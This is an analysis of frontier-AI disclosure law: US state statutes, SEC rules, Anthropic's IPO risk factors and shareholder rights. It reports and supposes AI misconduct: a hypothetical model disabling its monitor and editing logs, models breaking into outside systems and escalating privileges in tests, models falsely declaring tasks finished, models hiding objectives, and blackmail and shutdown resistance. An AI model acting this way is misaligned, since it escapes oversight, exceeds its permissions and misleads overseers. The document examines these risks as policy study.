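Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. Both laws cover the same subjects, but New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" each one. A regulator could use New York's wording to reject a vague framework.

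New York also gives its officials more control. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will enforce the law and can write further rules. A developer needs the office's agreement to send internal-use summaries less often than every three months, and the office can share the summaries with other government bodies. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so staff can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal decision.

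Large developers must also tell New York who owns them. A privately held developer must name everyone who holds an interest of 5 per cent or more, or who held that much in the previous five years, while a listed one only has to name owners of 50 per cent or more. By going public, Anthropic has reduced what it must tell the state about its owners, though shareholders have other ways to find out who owns it. OpenAI will have to give the longer list if it is still private. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), a developer that doesn't file this statement can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, and the office will publish a list of those that have filed.

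The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same ownership thresholds and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Its main addition is an annual audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must hire an independent auditor from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large, if that is later.

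The auditor must be able to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The company can require the auditor to read them on company premises without taking notes. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. If this rule had applied in 2026, Anthropic might have had to show that its joint business group with Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, didn't break it.

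The auditor reports whether the company substantially complied with the law, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Even the state might see only a redacted copy, because the law gives the attorney general and the emergency management agency access to the report "with redactions". If so, the company could remove an important passage, and officials would have only the company's explanation.

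This audit checks compliance, so a developer could pass it with a model that is still dangerous. It would be most useful for catching a company that had skipped particular tests it promised to run. The auditor has less reason to object if the company's framework promised very little.

Illinois may also protect more whistleblowers. Like California's SB 53, its law requires an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates to the employee, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents this as an advance on California. The more important change is an amendment to Illinois' general Whistleblower Act. The amendment protects any employee who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith, and it doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure. As worded, it might cover disclosures to an outside evaluator, which California's AI law does not protect. But the company must have broken the law, or at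 least the employee must believe so in good faith.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 for new models | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Published | Summaries where necessary | Framework and transparency reports | Framework and transparency reports | The same, plus a redacted audit |
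| Sent to officials | Framework and Model Reports | Internal-use summaries | Internal-use summaries and main owners | Internal-use summaries and main owners |
| Usual incident deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

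### California's rules for outside checkers

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on 9 September 2026 about those who check AI companies. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to act on choosing and regulating "independent verification organizations", which must have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive.

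Neither bill does what Illinois's SB 315 does. The official summary of SB 813, on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lists duties for the agency and the organisations it designates but none for developers, so a developer can apparently continue without an outside check. The organisations must report to the agency and the legislature each year, starting no sooner than 12 months after the agency first designates them, so the first reports may not appear until 2029.

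The bills may still help by making it clearer who counts as independent, since an investigator shouldn't have to work out alone what it can accept from a developer. *California is deciding who may verify AI* cites the free model use that METR accepted from OpenAI during its investigation.

### Federal law and the White House accord

Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, he said that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass one, the Daily Herald reported. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, made the same complaint in September in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

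A valid federal law pre-empts, or overrides, any state law that conflicts with it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order can't repeal a state law by itself, so developers still have to comply with state laws unless Congress or a court intervenes. A company could also argue that compulsory disclosure violates its right to free speech.

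If a future federal law on incident reporting is at least as strict as the states' own rules, the states can let developers follow it instead. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept the federal law only if it also required independent audits.

For now, the federal government relies on the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September 2026. The accord's deadline for hiring an external auditor is a year before Illinois can require one, so signatories could gain experience with audits before the law applies to them. But the accord doesn't cover companies that haven't signed it, and signatories face no legal penalty under it for missing the deadline.

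### An internal scenario under each regime

Suppose a large developer uses an unreleased model to write code and run experiments. In an assessment finished on 1 March 2027, staff conclude that the model could switch off the software that monitors it, and that this could make a catastrophe materially more likely. Later that month, during ordinary work, the model switches off the monitoring software and edits the logs to hide what it did. Staff discover this on 1 April. Nobody has been hurt, and no other company's computers are involved.

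| Regime | Who learns of the assessment | Who learns of the tampering |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Probably nobody, unless the company prepares to put the model on the European market | Probably nobody, for the same reason |
| California | Office of Emergency Services, by about 1 June or on the company's own schedule | The same office, by 16 April |
| New York | The new office in the Department of Financial Services, by about 1 June or on an agreed schedule | The same office, by 4 April |
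| Illinois | The emergency management agency, by about 1 June or on an agreed schedule | The agency and the attorney general, by 4 April |
| White House accord | Possibly the company's auditor | Possibly the company's auditor |

The developer would have to report the tampering in the three states because the model deceived it outside a test. If the model had instead openly broken into another company's computers without injuring anyone, the developer might not have to report anything. This is strange because the break-in, unlike the tampering, would have a victim.

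The public would not learn of the assessment through the state laws. An anonymized account of the tampering could appear in the annual reports due from California and New York on 1 January 2028, nine months after the discovery. Illinois does not have to produce its first report until 2029. Customers using the company's other models in the meantime would have no way to know that the incident had happened at that company.

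The public would probably learn more under Anthropic's voluntary policy, because its Risk Reports also cover some internal models. Anthropic could change that policy, but a state's deadline would still apply.

### No common scenario

None of these regimes requires all developers to run the same scenario. The American states specify how much harm counts as a catastrophe and three ways a model might contribute to one, but they let each developer choose its own thresholds and tests. The EU's Code comes closer because signatories must write scenarios and judge the risk against stated criteria, but each company writes its own scenarios. If one developer planned for a lone amateur and another for a foreign intelligence service, their results would not show which was better prepared.

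## What must a listed AI developer tell investors about risk?

American securities law protects people who buy shares, while the state AI laws are meant to protect people whom a model might harm. The heaviest disclosure duties under securities law begin when a developer sells shares to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these duties, can object if a company leaves out a fact that investors needed, but it can't stop the company from releasing a dangerous model.

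### From the prospectus to later reports

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public first files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Most of it is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances, its managers and its risks. SEC staff comment on whether the disclosure in drafts is adequate, and the company revises them. The staff don't judge whether the shares are a good investment or the products are safe. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, states on its cover that it takes effect only after a further amendment or on a date the SEC chooses.

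After listing, the company files an annual report on Form 10-K, which repeats and updates the risk factors. Shorter reports during the year cover important changes. Anthropic's first 10-K should be due by the end of March 2027.

Under a rule that the SEC adopted in 2023, a listed company must publicly report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. If thieves copied a listed developer's model weights and nobody got hurt, California's AI law would not treat the theft as a critical safety incident. The SEC's rule would probably still require an announcement, because the weights are among the company's most valuable assets. The company would have to describe the theft's nature, scope, timing and effect on the business,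 but it could leave out technical details that would hamper its response. The US attorney general can postpone an announcement to protect national security or public safety.

The same rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data, so it might not apply when a developer's model breaks into somebody else's computers, as in the attack on Hugging Face. A listed developer might still have to describe such an attack in a later report if it mattered enough to investors.

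### The risk-factor rule

Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky. The company must explain how each risk affects it, give each one its own heading and write in plain English. It must put risks that could apply to almost any company at the end. If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. Anthropic's section is about six times the 15-page threshold.

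Item 105 doesn't require a probability, a scenario, a test result or a plan for reducing the risk. SEC staff tend to object when a company softens a warning by describing its safeguards, since this can give investors false comfort. That makes sense for someone deciding whether to buy shares, but a member of the public would mainly want to know about the safeguards and how well they work.

### Materiality and harm to the public

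In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. For events that may never happen, its decision in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) tells courts to weigh the probability of the event against its magnitude for the company. A rough version is:

*expected loss to shareholders = probability of the event × loss to the company*

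Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 per cent chance each year that criminals use a model to shut down hospitals, costing patients and everyone else $300 billion. Of that, the developer would lose $5 billion through lawsuits and lost customers. The expected loss is $3 billion a year for the public and $50 million a year for the company. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion. At that rate, $50 million would be about 0.15 per cent of a year's revenue. Courts don't use a fixed percentage to decide what is material, and a possible bill of $5 billion might well be material even if it is unlikely. But the other $295 billion affects the calculation only if someone can make the company pay it or if it drives customers away.

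Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a developer is worth $1 trillion, a disaster that bankrupts it costs them $1 trillion, whether the damage to other people is $2 trillion or $20 trillion. thezvi gives an extreme example, writing that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

Anthropic's prospectus also treats its models' welfare as a financial risk to shareholders. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, the company raises the question of whether its models "possess or could develop forms of sentience or moral status". The prospectus covers the regulation, public pressure and accusations of "digital slavery" that could result, rather than what the models might be suffering.

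### Liability for misleading statements

Investors do much of the enforcement by suing. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought shares under a registration statement can sue if it contained a false statement of material fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from misleading them. They don't have to prove intent to deceive. For later reports, they usually sue under Rule 10b-5, which requires them to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't count as a misleading statement under that rule, though a half-truth can.

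This affects what companies write, because a long list of warnings makes it hard for an investor to claim later that nobody told him, while a confident statement about safety gives him something to sue over. Anthropic also warns that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). A developer worried about this has a reason to say less about danger outside its filings, which would be a perverse effect of a disclosure law.

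### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's risk-factor section, at 93 pages, is long even for a technology company. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Quantinuum's count shows that a company can have a long section without an unusually dangerous product. Anthropic's section also grew as the listing approached. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, counted roughly 80 pages of risk factors in a 261-page confidential draft in September. The section's share of the document, however, fell from about 31 per cent to 28.

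**Catastrophic risk.** Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, copy it, turn it into a weapon or let it act with great autonomy. These conditions would make a catastrophe more likely, but they aren't a risk scenario because they don't describe how one event would lead to the next. The warning gives no probability, although people at Anthropic have offered some elsewhere. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, has estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade. Both are personal guesses about AI in general, and a lawyer would be reluctant to include either in a document that investors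 can sue over.

Anthropic is more concrete about misuse. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated its Claude Code tool in September 2025 to try to break into roughly 30 targets, and succeeded in a few cases. It also concedes that people might get round its safeguards or that someone might accidentally switch them off. How well it checks customers' identities, it acknowledges, depends on how they access its models.

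**Models acting against instructions.** Anthropic tells investors that four models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests designed by an outside partner, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One model, working on a task that was impossible to complete, used a stored password to become an administrator, then collected more credentials and changed the system's settings. Anthropic notified those affected and, NDTV reports, found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with each other. It then suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training. The main gap is that Anthropic doesn't name the organisations, so investors can't compare its account with theirs.

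Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* lists less dramatic behaviour that Anthropic also disclosed, both in its own models and in other companies'. Models got round network restrictions, gave themselves permissions they shouldn't have had, and declared tasks finished without checking the results. For many customers, the last may be the most relevant risk in this section.

Anthropic admits that it may get worse at detecting such problems. Its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and the September draft called models' possible awareness of tests "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This makes every reassuring test result that Anthropic publishes less certain, so it is useful to have the admission in a document for which the company is legally liable.

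Anthropic explains step by step how AI-led research could outpace safeguards. Its models write code, run experiments, generate training data and help to test the safety of later models. A misaligned model doing this work could undermine the safety research or put weaknesses into its successors. CBS News quotes Anthropic's warning that such flaws might be "difficult to detect or remediate". Anthropic tracks the speed of this research with indicators that lag behind events, so it might recognise a major acceleration only afterwards. Models might also do more work on their own than people could review.

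The August Risk Report was more informative about how far this had gone. Investors might also want to know how much Anthropic spends on safety work. Wang and Soni report that the September draft called this work "resource-intensive" but gave no amount. Anthropic had said separately that safety work took about 6 per cent of its AI research computing in one sample week in July.

thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that AI-led research is also the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Investors therefore can't treat it as a side risk that cautious management would avoid.

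**Insurance and liability.** Anthropic warns that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe, without stating how much cover it has now or how large a loss would exceed it. It also expects that customers might sue over damage caused by AI agents they set up and supervised themselves. The possible harms include bodily injury and the release of hazardous substances, and the law on who would be responsible is unsettled.

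The warnings that reporters have quoted vary a great deal in how specific they are. A dash in this table means that the quoted passages give no past event or number:

| Risk | How it could happen | Past event or number | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | People misuse AI or give it too much autonomy | – | How likely it is |
| Misuse by hackers | Attackers manipulate a coding tool | About 30 targets in one campaign | How many attacks go unnoticed |
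| Models breaking into other systems | A test environment stays connected to the internet | Four models, 10 to 34 hours | What a longer or undetected escape would do |
| AI-led research | Flaws pass from one model to the next | – | Whether staff would notice in time |
| Theft of weights | Intruders or disloyal employees copy them | Training delayed by more than a month | Which attackers the new defences would stop |
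| Uninsured liability | One disaster exceeds what insurers can pay | – | The size of the gap |
| Loss of customers | Many can stop spending at any time | Top five provide about 25% of revenue | How many would leave after an accident |

The two most specific rows about AI come from Anthropic's investigations of past events. For dangers that haven't yet happened, the prospectus describes at most how they could come about. An investor can use "our five largest customers provide a quarter of our revenue" to estimate the loss if two of them left, but can't make a similar estimate from "could pose catastrophic risks".

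In its risk factors, SpaceX warns that the "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode of its Grok chatbot bring heightened risks, including harm to its reputation, exploitative images that people didn't consent to, and attention from regulators. This is more specific than "our AI could cause harm" because SpaceX names the features responsible, which it could switch off.

### Candour or legal protection?

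Mills calls the prospectus "unusually candid" and says that Anthropic is the first company in modern history to warn of such extreme dangers when going public. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the risk differs from ordinary technology risk because Anthropic wants investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that the technology could outpace safety.

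Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, points out that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. The Los Angeles Times column describes Anthropic's prospectus as typical. It quotes the company's statement that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful", which could appear in almost any company's prospectus.

thezvi's criticism concerns the wording. Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as routine, and plays down its own willingness to bear real costs for safety. One passage quoted by IBTimes UK supports the point about grammar. In it, concerns about catastrophe "have been raised" by people inside and outside the company, which leaves open whether the company itself shares them.

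Different parts of the document provide good evidence for each reading. A company seeking only legal protection could have described the four models' break-ins more vaguely and left out the 34 hours. The passages on extinction protect Anthropic from lawsuits but add almost nothing to what it has said elsewhere, and they are vaguer than its Risk Report. The number of pages doesn't show whether Anthropic is being honest.

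### Warning of a risk that has already happened

A warning can mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where most frontier developers are based, has ruled on this in two important cases.

The first involved Alphabet, Google's parent company. In early 2018 Google found a software bug that had exposed private data from its Google+ social network for about three years. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed, though it had listed privacy problems there only as something that could harm the business. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue over this, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

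Facebook warned in its 2016 annual report that its business could suffer if outsiders misused its users' data. Facebook already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained such data. It argued that the warning was about harm to its business, which hadn't yet happened. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit held that investors could still sue, because Facebook had presented the misuse itself as hypothetical. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question, so the ruling stands.

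In both cases the court decided only that the lawsuits could go ahead. Other courts have been less strict. In a 2015 case about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that risk factors are about the future and that nobody would read them as a report on the present. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, companies might protect themselves by listing every past mishap, and investors would then struggle to find the important ones. For an AI developer, that drawback seems worth accepting, because an investor who reads that models "could" escape from a test will estimate the danger very differently after learning that four already have.

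By this standard, Anthropic's account of the four break-ins looks safe. Its wording on blackmail is harder to judge. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* noted that the September draft presented blackmail and resistance to shutdown as possibilities, although testers had seen a Claude 4 model attempt blackmail in 2025. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic limits the warning in the final version to future systems, but Mills reports that Anthropic admits AI models, including its own, have already behaved this way. The reports could both be right if the prospectus contains both statements. A court would read the statements together, and the admission would help Anthropic.

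The warning that someone may disable safeguards by accident raises a similar question, because Anthropic had already disclosed that its contractors' chats ran for eleven months without biological-weapons filters. An investor could argue that "may" was too weak a word after that, whatever the cause. The investor would still have to show that a reasonable shareholder would have cared about the missing filters, which might be harder than showing that the public would have.

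### What annual reports contain

Most listed companies write much less about AI than Anthropic does. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 30,000 annual reports filed with the SEC over five years by more than 7,000 companies. The share of companies mentioning an AI risk rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024. Companies most often mentioned legal and competitive risks, and increasingly mentioned cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI. Many disclosures were generic or lacked detail on what the company was doing about the risk.

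The increase is too large to ignore, but it doesn't show an equal improvement in how well companies understand their risks. Lawyers copy each other's warnings, and a company is more likely to be sued for leaving one out than for including an unnecessary one. Nearly all of these companies use AI rather than develop frontier models, so the study describes corporate habits well but is a poor guide to what a developer like Anthropic would disclose.

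### Proposals for better disclosure

In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", explain how their boards oversee its use and report any material effects on their operations and customers. A shared format would make companies easier to compare, since one firm may use "AI" to mean a chatbot and another to mean an old forecasting formula. The SEC has to respond publicly to the recommendations but doesn't have to adopt them. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, preferred to rely on existing rules, which already require companies to disclose the material effects of any technology.

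Atkins has a point about the danger of writing a new rule for every invention, but the existing rules have produced many generic warnings. For frontier developers, the proposal on board oversight would probably help most. Investors could learn, for instance, whether directors see a worrying test result before a model's release or only afterwards. The proposal wouldn't require a developer to disclose the result itself.

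Ilan Strauss and co-authors have proposed a more ambitious use of the system, in which SEC disclosure would help to govern AI. The attraction is practical. Listed companies already have the staff, auditors and legal liability that voluntary safety reports mostly lack, so a regulator wouldn't have to build everything from nothing. There are several objections:

- Materiality would still exclude harm that costs shareholders little, unless Congress or the SEC changed the test.
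- Private developers don't file these reports, so a company could avoid the duty by staying private.
- The SEC's staff know accounting and securities law, and would need outside help to tell a good model test from a poor one.
- A public filing couldn't safely describe a developer's defences in detail.

The first objection is the most serious. Requiring developers to report standard test results every year could help both investors and the public. But the filing would still include a hospital's risk from a model only because the hospital might sue or cancel its contract.

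Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" covering the harms that other people bear. He and Oxfam have assembled a register of 103 AI risks that records who bore the harm and whether a remedy exists. By his account, Anthropic's prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. The proposed statement would have to explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

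Customers could use the answers to those questions. Some of Chakravorti's other examples fit Anthropic less well. Anthropic did not make the Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people, and the Kenyan workers he mentions labelled toxic text for OpenAI. It is reasonable to expect a company to report on harm from its own models, but a list of every harm AI has caused would bring back the problem of generic warnings.

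Chakravorti would base the statement on Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh the public's interests as well as shareholders' profits. Delaware law already requires such a company to report on how it has served the people its conduct affects. He says Anthropic's disclosures so far describe its efforts rather than results. But the law requires that report only every two years and only for shareholders. The people whose losses he wants to count would have no right to demand the new statement.

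## What can shareholders force a private or founder-controlled developer to disclose?

Shareholders have rights that the rest of the public lacks. They can vote at company meetings, inspect some company records, and sometimes put a request for information to a vote of all shareholders. What those rights are worth depends on who owns the developer and who controls the votes. In December 2026, the main American developers compared as follows:

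| Developer | Ownership | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private | A non-profit foundation, which appoints the directors |
| Anthropic | Listed since 19 November 2026 | Seven co-founders on most matters, though a trust elects most directors |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | Elon Musk, through supervoting shares |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, listed | Google's two founders hold about half of the votes |
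| Meta | Listed | Mark Zuckerberg, through supervoting shares |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Listed | Nobody, since each share has one vote and no holder has a majority |

Supervoting shares carry more votes than ordinary ones. At Meta, they give Zuckerberg more than half the votes although he owns less than 15 per cent of the shares, according to Cory Weinberg of the news site The Information.

Companies are increasingly going public with more than one class of shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites Jay Ritter's finding that 41 per cent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 did so, against about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades. Big investors have objected for years, but they keep buying. Ritter also found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable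 shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the higher returns, since the most sought-after companies can also demand the best terms. Still, these figures give investors little financial reason to hold out for better voting rights.

OpenAI may not stay private for long. It filed a confidential prospectus with the SEC in June 2026, and its executives are aiming to list in 2027, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026). On 3 December, its president, Greg Brockman, told staff to prepare for the "increasing scrutiny" that public companies face. When an interviewer asked him a month earlier whether OpenAI would be ready in 2027, he said "I think so", according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*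 (2026). SEC staff can read a confidential prospectus, but the public can't until the company publishes it. Anthropic published its own 24 days before trading began, and if OpenAI does the same, outsiders will have that long to study its risk factors.

### Why private developers don't file public reports

An American company has to start filing public reports when it lists its shares, sells shares in a registered public offering, or has more than $10 million in assets and too many shareholders. For decades, the limit was 500 shareholders. It hastened Google's listing in 2004, as the founders told investors at the time. In 2012, Congress raised the limit to 2,000 in the JOBS Act, a law to help young companies raise money. A limit of 500 still applies to shareholders who aren't "accredited", a term for people and institutions that the SEC considers wealthy or expert enough to look after themselves.

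The count leaves out many of the people who have money in the company. Employees who received shares as pay don't count, and a fund usually counts as one shareholder however many people invest in it. For example, a developer could have 1,500 funds and wealthy individuals as shareholders, 4,000 employees with shares, and 50,000 people who invested through the funds, and still be 500 short of the limit.

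A private company can also decide who may buy its shares. While Anthropic was private, any sale of its shares without its board's approval was void (Anthropic, 2026). A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can therefore avoid public reporting for as long as private investors will fund it.

Private ownership also takes away small shareholders' main tool. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a company must usually include a qualifying shareholder's proposal in its voting papers, so the shareholder doesn't have to pay to contact the other shareholders. The rule applies only to companies that have registered their shares with the SEC. OpenAI hasn't, so even an investor with billions of dollars in the company can't use it.

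### What private investors can get

Large investors negotiate their own access to company information. A typical contract gives a major investor annual and quarterly accounts, a budget, and sometimes the right to send an observer to board meetings. An investor could in principle demand safety test results too. But these contracts normally require the investor to keep the information confidential, and they normally end when the company goes public, so the public gains little from them.

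A large investment doesn't guarantee good information. By November 2023, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman that month, Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Microsoft then obtained a non-voting observer's seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

Smaller shareholders have to rely on the law. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law lets any shareholder inspect certain records for a proper purpose. A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing must show a "credible basis" for suspecting it. Delaware narrowed the law in 2025, and inspection now generally covers formal documents such as board minutes, the papers directors received, and three years of annual accounts. It would rarely cover emails, test logs or transcripts of what a model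 did.

Even these records can be revealing. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. A shareholder in the privately held company inspected its records and found no sign that the directors had regularly discussed food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let him sue the directors for failing to set up a system to monitor food safety.

An OpenAI shareholder could try the same after the attack on Hugging Face. If the minutes showed that directors had never asked whether agents could escape from tests, that would be evidence against them. But the company can insist that the shareholder keep the records confidential, so the public would probably learn about them only through a lawsuit. Shareholders who must present evidence of wrongdoing to see the records will usually get access only after something has gone wrong.

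### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI's private investors don't choose its directors. Its non-profit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the right to appoint and remove all of them, which matters more than how the shares are divided. When the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation kept about 26 per cent of the business, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors had the rest. OpenAI has raised more money since, so these percentages will have changed.

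The foundation also has a safety and security committee that can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. The committee is therefore better placed than any shareholder to demand a test result or a company stress test, but it doesn't have to publish what it learns. The foundation must file a public tax return every year, which covers its finances and its leaders' pay but has no section on dangerous models.

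A charity has no shareholders who could sue directors for neglecting its purpose. State attorneys general enforce that purpose on the public's behalf, which is why those of California and Delaware could negotiate over the restructuring. Among other commitments, they secured one that directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' profits in decisions about safety and security. The attorneys general can go to court if a commitment is broken, which gives them far more power than a shareholder with a Section 220 request, but they decide how much to tell the public.

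If the foundation keeps its present powers after OpenAI goes public, people who buy OpenAI's shares won't elect any of the company's directors.

### Asking through Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet

The public can't easily buy shares in OpenAI, but it can buy shares in Microsoft, which owns a stake in OpenAI and must publish accounts. In October 2025, Microsoft reported that this investment had reduced its quarterly profit by $3.1 billion. Given the size of Microsoft's stake, this implied that OpenAI had lost more than $11 billion in three months, a figure OpenAI had not published.

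This worked because accounting rules required Microsoft to report its share of the losses. No similar rule requires an investor to report the test results or security breaches of a company it has invested in, so Microsoft's shareholders would have to ask for them.

The same approach looks weak for Anthropic. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of its shares, according to The Tech Portal, but these are Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them. Even if every Amazon shareholder voted for Amazon to obtain and publish Anthropic's unredacted Risk Reports, the vote wouldn't bind Amazon's directors. If the directors asked for the reports anyway, Anthropic could refuse, and Amazon would have no votes with which to challenge the refusal. Amazon may already know a good deal about Anthropic, but a confidentiality agreement could prevent it from publishing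 what it knows.

Shareholders would do better to ask Amazon about its own exposure to Anthropic. Anthropic has agreed to spend $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business and $111 billion with Google's, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures that thezvi quotes. If a serious accident forced Anthropic to stop training or withdraw its models, Amazon could lose money both as a shareholder and as a supplier. Amazon could publish a scenario analysis of those losses without Anthropic's permission. The analysis would cover only part of the danger, but it would show investors how far the losses from one developer's accident could spread to other companies.

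### The arithmetic of Anthropic's shares

Anthropic has five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, employees and the co-founders | Most matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | The same matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of the seven directors | No |
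| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic has only one Class F share. It votes on the three directors whom the trust doesn't elect and on shareholder proposals generally, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Its voting weight adjusts to stay at 50.1 per cent even if Anthropic issues more Class A shares, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of the seven co-founders can decide how it votes.

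Suppose that a pension fund proposes a yearly company stress test with published results. Every outside shareholder supports it, and the co-founders oppose it. Besides the Class F share, the co-founders have about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, including some stock options, according to the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, which means there were about 13.3 billion of them. The co-founders therefore had roughly 13 per cent. If they have the same proportion of the Class A votes, the result is:

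*votes against = 50.1% + (13% × 49.9%) ≈ 57%*

The proposal fails with about 43 per cent in favour. The co-founders' share of the vote may be higher than calculated, because the 13.3 billion figure includes Class N shares, which wouldn't vote. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warns Class A shareholders in the filing that they generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

The co-founders could sell or give away nearly all their Class A shares without losing this control. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holding, and Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98 per cent and still have a say over the Class F share.

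Outsiders can win if they persuade four co-founders or if the co-founders fail to agree, in which case the Class F share generally follows the split among Class A votes. If six co-founders were evenly divided and the seventh abstained, the public could decide the outcome. That seems unlikely for a group that has stayed together since leaving OpenAI in 2020, but safety is the subject they might disagree about most seriously.

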